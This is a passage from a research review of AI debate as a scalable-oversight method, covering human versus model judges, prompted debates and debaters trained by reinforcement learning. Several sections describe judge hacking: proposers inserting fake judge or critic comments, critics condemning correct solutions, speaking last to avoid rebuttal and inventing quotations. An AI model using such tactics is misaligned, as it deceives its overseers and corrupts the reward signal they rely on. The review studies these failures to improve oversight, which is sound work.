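A model judge is good enough for much of the preparatory work. Researchers can use one to find out whether a prompt makes debaters concede, whether one side's statements are consistently longer, or whether one version of a protocol is hopeless. Khan and colleagues needed thousands of verdicts to compare their debaters, and hiring people to judge every combination would have been too expensive. When several different models agree on a large difference with the arguments tested in both orders, it makes sense for human judges to check that difference first.

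Model judges can overestimate or underestimate how much debate helps people. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate's advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large with a model judge as with human judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, most model judges did not show a benefit that people received. Because the error can go in either direction, a team cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

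Model judges also cannot show which arguments will mislead people. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured longer arguments, even weaker ones, and sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified despite instructions not to. To reduce such effects, they kept transcripts to a fixed length and ran every debate in both orders. These measures make a model judge fairer between debaters, but they do not give it the weaknesses of a human judge. Those weaknesses determine how a debater could win by exploiting a human judge's errors, which is known as judge hacking.

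Human and model judges also differ in confidence. In Khan and colleagues' study, people were somewhat underconfident after debates. Keeping only the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. In Carro and colleagues' study, models with a planted false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. A rule such as "send doubtful cases to an expert" could therefore work well with one kind of judge and fail with the other.

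Adding model judges does not solve this if they are copies of the same model. Carro and colleagues put 216 of their participants into groups of three that had read the same debate, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time, about what three independent judges with 59% accuracy would achieve. Panels of three and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs did not improve significantly after debate, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. Seven judges drawn from different models did improve after discussing the debate, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but they also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

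Training could bring a model judge closer to people, but the training target matters. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 569 of the student debates. Training it to predict the correct answer raised its accuracy to the level of Claude 2.1, a stronger model, while training it to reproduce the human judges' reasoning lowered its accuracy. Training on correct answers produces a better judge but possibly a worse stand-in for people, because it also removes the errors that people make.

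If a company intends to use a model as the judge in practice, testing that model directly shows the order effects and blind spots that will matter, and human results would be a poor proxy for them. Results from one model judge still don't carry over to another, as the spread from GPT-5.2 to Gemma shows.

A claim about human supervision still needs some human judgments, made on the same transcripts that the model judges read. A sample of 100 independent judgments measures human accuracy to within about 10 percentage points either way, which is enough to detect a model judge whose accuracy is far from that of people. Comparing two protocols usually requires several times as many judgments per condition. In the talk, Michael expects that making debate competitive will take many people in the loop and investment on the scale of today's RLHF pipelines, because models are still not very good at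 judging or debating.

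## Prompted debates judged by weaker models

When a weaker model judges debates between prompted models, the experiment needs no human judges and no training. The running cost is model calls, which can be very cheap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paid $58 for 976 debates, or about six cents each, between two copies of Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge.

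At that price, a small team can run the experiment several times, but the result depends heavily on which models the team pairs.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest early test, using the nine tasks and roughly 5 million model calls described earlier. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides. Three tasks hid a passage from the judge. Five others, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, covered exam questions, common misconceptions, logic, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The ninth task included images.

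Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate on hidden-passage tasks | Debate when the judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the transcripts. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was not a weak supervisor. That leaves two judges that test whether debate helps a weaker model supervise a stronger one on tasks where no information is hidden from the judge. They produced one small gain and one unclear result. Millions more calls to the same models would not have added a third suitable judge.

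Even on the hidden-passage tasks, every judge did best when it read the passage itself. The debaters' quotations only partly replaced the text that the experimenters had withheld.

Most changes to the procedure made little difference. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and neither did giving the judge six worked examples. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either changed nothing or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge relies less on the debaters' better reasoning when it follows its own.

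They also tested open consultancy, a more realistic version in which the consultant defends whichever answer it chose. This needed no new transcripts, because they could reuse those in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. Judges usually agreed with the consultant, even when it was wrong. In the matching form of debate, an opponent argued against the model's chosen answer, and judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Training on these verdicts would often reward the strong model for its existing mistakes under consultancy, and less often under debate.

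### Gaps wider than any that were measured

Kenton and colleagues had too few judges to show how the result changes with the gap in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used 13 models in their debates, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o. They measured general ability by Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, and took the ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that the weaker side wins:

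P(weaker side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A rating gap of 400 points gives the weaker side a 9% chance of winning. Engels and colleagues calculated separate ratings for each model as a debater and as a judge, and fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability. On three of the four datasets, stronger models were better judges but not noticeably more successful debaters. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, both ratings changed little with general ability.

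The fitted lines give an estimate of how often supervision succeeds at any gap. The calculation allows for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check must succeed. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, in which models look for a hidden culprit, find sabotaged code or stop a simulated AI system from escaping. Success rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

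Much of debate's apparent safety advantage over the other three games in these figures comes from how often random choices succeed. As Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

The 400-point gap is also larger than any in the data. The models' ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the widest measurable gap was 274 points, at which the weaker side would win 17% of the time. Extrapolating from 274 to 400 assumes that the lines stay straight, although according to the same paper, skill at a game eventually levels off. Only 20 questions came from each dataset. The study is better evidence that the judge's ability matters than of any particular success rate.

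### Five pairs with opposite results

In Elasky and colleagues' version of debate, one copy of the strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem, and another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree with it. Both then make two speeches, and the weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. They compare this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, which makes open consultancy a fairer baseline than the usual consultancy.

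The judge saw the whole problem. The code task used 976 programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The puzzle task used the 120 problems of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model works out the rule behind some coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

Most of the proposers' solutions were correct, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. To prevent this, Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. For each of these two classes,

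F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 74% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 74% but its macro-F1 is only about 43%, because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge's error rate, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points | 19.5% → 12.1% |
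| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points | 19.2% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points | 30.3% → 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points | 18.1% → 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 23.6% → 22.4% |

Only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. The code experiments would probably have detected a gain of 3 to 5 points, so debate may have helped the bottom two pairs slightly. The puzzle results are much less precise, and the 95% interval for the two Claude models runs from 6 to 26 points. The gains also look smaller in plain accuracy, at 7 to 11 points.

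Neither the size of the models nor the size gap between debater and judge explains which pairs gained. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B have almost the same number of parameters, but only the Qwen pair gained. Its debater was 3.5 times as large as its judge, while the debaters in the two pairs that gained nothing were six and nearly nine times as large as theirs.

The number of problems each model can solve is no better a guide to whether criticism helps. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had nearly identical gaps, of 8.5 and 8.7 points, and the smaller Qwen pair had a wider one. Qwen3.5-35B benefited from a larger model's criticism, but its own criticism did not help Qwen3-4B.

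### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

They measured the critic's advantage by comparing its agree-or-disagree decisions with the verdicts of a judge that saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in all three successful pairs. It was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pair, so the judge in those pairs had almost nothing to gain from the critic's opinion.

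To see whether judges checked the claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts. In the successful pairs, judges did some checking of their own in 78% to 100% of the sampled verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B judges checked less often when they had a critic. The rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B.

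Two of the transcripts illustrate the difference. In one, the task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The larger Qwen critic pointed out that the program accepted totals that no tree could have. The judge then tried three nodes and a total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program. In the other, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrote a table that wrongly listed a special case for 0 in the code, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

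The explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it. A measure unrelated to success would still rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues considered several measures. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so we can't tell whether failing just one would be enough to make debate fail. No person checked Claude Opus's labels. The open-weight pairs worked only on code and the two proprietary pairs only on puzzles, so the effects of the task can't be separated from those of the models.

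The judges in these pairs may also have succeeded simply by copying a better critic. After hearing the critic, they scored within 3 points of it, which is what copying would produce. The review suggests that they did more than copy, but the scores alone don't show this.

The critic had no reason to mislead anyone. The instructions for the code task describe a collaborative review that both participants can win. If people could rely on the stronger model to be honest, they could use its verdict directly, without a judge. The experiment shows that some weak judges make good use of honest criticism, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a critic that was trying to deceive them.

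### A stronger judge and a different prompt

Elasky and colleagues then changed the judge while keeping everything else the same. They took the transcripts from the larger Qwen pair and had Qwen3.5-122B judge them in place of Qwen3.5-35B. This required only new verdicts. They also tried a simpler set of instructions for both judges:

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
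| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The scores are macro-F1, and the last gain is not significant. The debate score barely changes across the four rows. The gain shrinks from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the stronger judge does much better without a critic.

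The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, trace an example through the code and find a specific failing input before rejecting a program. The 35B judge sometimes invented a failing input and rejected a correct program. Removing these instructions helped the judge in consultancy and hardly affected it in debate. Nearly half of debate's original 14-point gain over consultancy came from instructions that had made the consultancy baseline worse, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable figure for this pair.

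The simpler prompt, however, lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts that the software couldn't read. Debate still brought this pair no significant gain. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so the 14.0 and 15.7 points found there have not been tested in the same way.

### What a team with one pair would have reported

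A team that could run only Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B would have found no benefit in nearly a thousand debates and reasonably reported that debate fails. It would have reported the same with gpt-oss. With the larger Qwen pair and the original instructions, it would have reported a large success and overestimated the benefit by about a factor of two. Each experiment would have had plenty of questions, so the error bars would have been narrow and the team could not have spotted the problem from them.

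Price is a poor reason to choose the smallest pair. Running all four formats, with the proposers' answers already saved, cost about $80 for the smaller Qwen pair, $130 for the larger one and $9 for gpt-oss. It cost about $500 for the two Claude models, even with an eighth as many problems. A team that has to run everything on its own hardware has a better reason to use small models, but small judges can fail for reasons unrelated to debate. When Elasky and colleagues tried Qwen3.5-4B as a judge, it got stuck repeating itself so often that they left out its results.

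A null result from a small critic and judge is still useful if the team finds out why it happened. The team can compare the critic's accuracy with that of the judge working alone on a few hundred problems with known answers, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, the experiment has not tested whether a stronger critic would help. If the judge ignores good criticism, the null result reflects that judge's failure to use it.

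Some of these results suggest that debate helps most when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is intermediate. Gemma 7B gained little from Gemini Pro 1.5's debates, and a judge as strong as the debaters has little to gain. The results from Carro and colleagues don't fit this pattern well. They estimated that the gap was widest for people and the open-weight models and narrowest for the proprietary ones. Yet people improved after a debate, and of two proprietary judges, GPT-5.2 improved while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse.

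*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also goes against the pattern for one small judge, Qwen-2.5-7B. Consultants arguing for the wrong side greatly reduced the accuracy of both Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-4o. Debate was more robust than consultancy, especially for the smaller model, but this comparison doesn't show whether debate made the small judge more accurate than it was alone.

Keeping the judge the same while the debaters improve, the reverse of the Qwen experiment, is more relevant to supervising stronger systems. Elasky and colleagues paired each judge with only one debater. Kenton and colleagues varied the debaters and found that stronger ones slightly raised judge accuracy on tasks where the passage was hidden from the judge, with no clear pattern on tasks where the judge saw everything. Those tests used only opening arguments, and the strongest debater was Gemini Pro 1.5,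 which is now far behind the best models.

### Faulty answer keys

Prompted debates need no human judges, but someone still has to check the answer key. Elasky and colleagues rejected most of the benchmarks they considered because models already scored nearly perfectly on them or the labels were unreliable.

The same group had earlier run an experiment on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks. After a debate, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked as incorrect, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The group traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. In one task, the instructions implied that a series of dates should include both the first and last day, but the test required one date fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge agreed with them, so all three were wrong according to the answer key.

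A review that relied mostly on AI models flagged problems in 646 of the tasks, or 57%, and the group eventually revised 768 tasks. Without that work, the experiment would have wrongly suggested that debate makes judges much worse, and running more debates on the same tasks would only have made that conclusion look more certain.

### One critique in place of a full debate

Most of the benefit in the successful pairs came from the critic's opening statement. When the judge saw only the solution and that statement, its macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from its score after a full debate, and it reached the same verdict in both formats on 94% to 99% of problems. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that one round did as well as three.

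With the proposers' answers already saved, running one critique and a verdict instead of the full debate cut the cost from $58 to $21 for the larger Qwen pair, from $59 to $15 for the Gemini pair, and from $184 to $91 for the Claude pair.

The critic's independence matters more than the amount of text the judge reads. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant on the code task, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first. The larger Qwen pair gained 2.1 points, which was not significant, and the smaller pair lost 5.6. When two models each defend their own work, the judge gets no explanation of what is wrong with either solution.

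A team that only wants verdicts on finished answers can therefore start with one critique and add rebuttals if they prove useful. The result may not hold once debaters train against the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal then helps, and helps more when the judge is weak.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

If a weak judge struggles to choose between two experts, the experts could try to settle the question themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult multiple-choice questions, keeping the 620 cases in which two different models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point on which they differed, and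 either could switch to the other's answer.

The main judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Averaged over both judges, two pairs of experts and three sets of questions, the results were:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

A judge who knows only the two experts' answers, one of which is right, would score 50% by tossing a coin. So although the debate figure is much higher than 19.6%, these judges on average got nothing from the arguments beyond the two answers themselves.

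Disagreement resolution beat debate by 4.3 points when the experts were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 21.3 points when they were two open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Which method did better depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they answered each set of questions alone. With the weakest judge, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points, but with the two stronger ones, debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

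That comparison covers only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because the judges did not differ enough in ability on the questions used for the other pair. The differences among the stronger judges are small, so the change of direction needs repeating. There is a straightforward reason to expect it, though. When the experts agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so

accuracy ≈ P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree) × judge's accuracy in those cases

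The experts agreed at least 96% of the time, so a better judge can add no more than about 4 points to disagreement resolution. In a debate, however, the judge has to decide every question.

This makes the method useful when the judge is weak and the experts are honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Even then, always trusting the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the experts' discussion did. When the experts agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it almost never caught a mistake they shared.

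## Debaters trained by reinforcement learning, and a cheaper substitute

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models, but most experiments have prompted models to debate without training them to. These experiments can't show how well a judge does against debaters that have learned over thousands of rounds what persuades it.

### Why training costs more than prompting

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a judge or a program scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The adjusted model then has to produce new attempts. Training debaters this way therefore requires a new batch of debates at every step, plus compute for the adjustments, whereas an experiment with prompted debaters needs only one batch.

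Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, set out the arithmetic for their own runs. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them on each token. Every step covered 64 questions with eight debates on each, because their method compares an attempt with the average of the attempts at the same question. If every turn reaches its maximum of 768 tokens, one step of 512 debates costs roughly this much:

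| Part of the step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and earlier turns | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing the debates | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Adjusting the model | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

Wells and colleagues put the total at about $2.50 a step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. Running four set-ups three times each costs $3,000 in total. A single run contains 51,200 debates, whereas Elasky and colleagues paid $58 for 976 prompted debates. A larger or newer model can easily cost ten times as much.

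Those prices come from a rented training service. Teams that train on their own hardware also need a lot of memory. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Training the largest for 120 iterations took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

None of Guan and Hou's models learned to debate. They used a form of debate in which a prover splits a claim into smaller claims, an estimator gives each a probability of being true, and the prover picks one to examine further. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives the theory assumes and what models can learn in training, and they say that scale alone does not explain it. Their evidence doesn't rule that explanation out, though. The prover received only 20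 updates in 100 iterations and its behaviour barely changed, so the experiment gives little evidence of what a trained debater would do.

### Early training on hidden passages

In 2023, Anthropic trained models at the level of Claude 2 to debate about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. It ran prompted and best-of-N versions first, to reduce the risk of wasting an expensive training run (Radhakrishnan, 2023, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*). Each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other's arguments.

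Training made the debaters more persuasive, and judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But the team was training the judge on correct answers at the same time, and Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. The gain is therefore stronger evidence that training the judge improves accuracy than that training the debaters does.

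In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained copies of Llama 3 8B to debate before a fixed judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Instead of full reinforcement learning, they used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The debater wrote two versions of each speech, the program continued the debate to its end from each version, and the judge's confidence determined how strongly training favoured one over the other. They did this twice, adding 7,512 pairs each time, and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to save memory.

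The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but there was no such trend for consultants trained to persuade the same judge. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves.

Refutation added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. The judge was also a much more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was access to the story. So the experiment shows that training can make debaters more informative, but it doesn't test debate with a judge less skilled than the debaters.

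### Google DeepMind's training runs

In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported training on tasks where the judge sees the whole problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. One model, of about the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles:

1. As the proposer, it reasons privately and writes a solution.
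2. As the critic, it reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that never changes, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

These rewards do not depend on the correct answers, which DeepMind used only to measure the results and to train a separate model for comparison. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

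DeepMind also trained a proposer without a critic, and the proposer soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It inserted comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

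With a critic, the proposer's accuracy rose more slowly, reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also held roughly steady for much longer. Staying at the peak matters more in practice than reaching a higher one, because when a task has no known answers, nobody can tell when to stop training.

The critic exists only to improve the training signal. The DeepMind team explains in its summary that the finished system would keep the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The team therefore accepts some dishonesty from the critic, as long as the proposer's solutions improve.

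Training also overrode the models' instructions. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic with a more combative prompt. When DeepMind told the proposer to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to a similar peak. Elasky and colleagues showed that prompted debates can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions, but some of that dependence may disappear once the debaters learn from rewards.

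### What "45% of the gap" means

The peak accuracies on held-out problems were 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with rewards for correct answers. DeepMind reports that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The formula resembles performance gap recovered (PGR), but it measures progress from the model trained without a critic instead of from the weak supervisor. Taking the judge's own 66.7% as the supervisor's score gives a different picture:

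| Starting point | Trained without a critic | Trained with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without a critic | 0 | 0.45 |
| The judge's own accuracy | 0.56 | 0.76 |

On the usual scale, most of the recovery happened without debate, and debate added 0.20. DeepMind's version is a reasonable way to isolate the critic's contribution, but its 45% is not comparable with the figures from weak-to-strong experiments.

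The figure is also imprecise because it rests on three runs without a critic, four debate runs with varying settings and a single run with correct-answer rewards. The share recovered would have been 37% if that last run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. DeepMind calculates a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but says this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Both peaks also depend on using the correct answers to pick the best moment in training.

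### What the critic adds to the cost

Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak. DeepMind cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two roles stable. About half of each batch trained the critic instead of the proposer. Each attempt also required an extra written turn and gave the judge more to read.

If both roles share one set of parameters, learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Separate parameters would avoid this but double the memory required. The software is more complicated either way.

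Giving the proposer a second turn uses still more compute, and whether it helps depends on the judge. DeepMind weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the proposer did best when it could reply to the critique, nearly matching the accuracy of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The reply did not help when the judge was the normal one.

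Using fewer problems to save money can distort the results. When DeepMind trained on a fifth of the data, the proposer without a critic increased its training reward faster but did worse on held-out problems. The team suggests that the judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A small dataset could therefore make judge hacking look worse, relative to real learning, than it would in a full-sized run.

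Methods that used fewer resources to protect the judge did not work. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster judge hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

### A critic that learned to exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues used a similar game but ended up more worried about the critic. Their proposer solved the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and the judge was usually Llama 3.1 8B. The critic spoke once in one version, while a longer version also included a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic.

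With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy was between those of a model trained without a critic and a model trained on correct answers, as the team had hoped. In the longer version, however, the judge got much worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions after the first 50 steps.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, correct or not. In the longer version, it often agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though that judge was almost always right at the start of training.

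The proposer kept improving, which only requires that correct solutions receive more reward than incorrect ones on average. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 1% of incorrect ones, it is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still ten times as likely to be rewarded. That difference may shrink as the critic improves, until the rewards carry little information about correctness.

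Each result comes from a single run, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the no-critic baseline. Their study gives a clear example of judge hacking, but it can't establish how much debate helped the proposer.

### Why the two studies differ

DeepMind's explanation is that the task was saturated. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. DeepMind used harder problems and did not weaken its model in this way.

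This could well matter, because if nearly every solution is correct, a critic has almost no real errors to find and can win most debates only by misleading the judge. But the critic in DeepMind's task had much the same incentive to mislead. At the peak, about three-quarters of the proposer's answers were correct, so a critic that attacked only wrong answers would have lost most debates.

Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules, under which the critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, gets no reward for honesty and speaks last. They expect the same problem with other models and tasks. But DeepMind's basic game had all three of these features, and its judge still performed well.

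A more likely reason is the length of the critiques. DeepMind limited them to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over, while Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per turn, or roughly 575 words. In DeepMind's preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Those runs used capable models and unsaturated problems, so these conditions were not enough to prevent judge hacking.

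Even with the limits, DeepMind's critic used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors. With a 150-word limit, it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The limit curbs these tricks, but it may also stop the critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake. DeepMind thinks judge hacking is probably the default when the players are unrestricted.

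The judge's ability also matters. DeepMind's normal judge reasoned through each solution at length, and the reward averaged eight of its verdicts. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real. DeepMind's setup also differed in retraining all the model's parameters and using a lower learning rate.

A fairly small experiment could separate the effects of task difficulty and critique length by training the Qwen model on easy and hard problems, with critiques limited to either 100 words or 768 tokens. Three repeats of each combination would make 12 runs, or $3,000 at the prices Wells and colleagues paid. The six runs on hard problems would cost more because they would need longer private reasoning. If short critiques protected the judge even on easy problems, saturation could not be the main cause.

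Persuading a judge of the truth may be difficult in itself, which is a harder problem to fix. DeepMind trained a critic with access to correct answers in two ways. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when the reward depended on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the critic's arguments may have changed them too rarely. Either way, a critic can correctly identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge. This may be one reason why debate was less accurate than training with correct-answer rewards.

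### Best-of-N in place of training

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Arcadia Alignment (2026) tried to get some of the same information without training a model. The team generated a large pool of solutions and critiques, then calculated what would happen if each side could choose its best attempts. Selecting outputs that the judge rates highly imitates the direction training would push a model.

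For each question, the debater wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique:

50 + (50 × 50) + (50 × 50 × 20) = 52,550 calls

This cost about $500 a question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered with a single word, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score. Judging took half an hour on one data-centre chip and cost about $3.

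At that price, the 28 questions in the study would cost about $14,000, more than four times as much as the 12 training runs in Wells and colleagues' example. The method is cheap only compared with training a frontier model. Rebuttals account for 95% of the calls, and without them a question would need 2,550 calls and cost roughly $25.

One pool serves for every strength of selection. If n solutions are drawn at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and the highest-scoring one is kept, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked r (where N is the best) is

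(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The program applies the same formula to the critiques, but favours those that lower the judge's score most. It then uses the resulting scores to select solutions and checks how often they are correct.

The questions came from programming contests, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Arcadia chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually failed. When the proposer was selected only for the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the puzzles but fell on the programming questions. Adding one ordinary critique reduced this judge hacking on programming and Lean. Adding rebuttals then improved accuracy on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on Lean.

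Choosing stronger critiques made almost no difference on average, but it helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the better critiques included a worked example on which the program failed. On another question, even the strongest critiques contained no such example, and selecting for persuasiveness lowered accuracy.

Arcadia does not consider this conclusive. The estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, because they depend on fewer critiques. The questions may have been too easy once a critic was present, or the proposer may not have been under enough pressure to make a better critic necessary.

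The comparison may also overstate how well the ordinary critic would work in training, because it averages the critic's effect on a solution's score over 50 critiques, whereas the proposer's reward for an attempt in a training run usually depends on one. In a follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia's post, averaging over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one helped very little except on programming questions with rebuttals.

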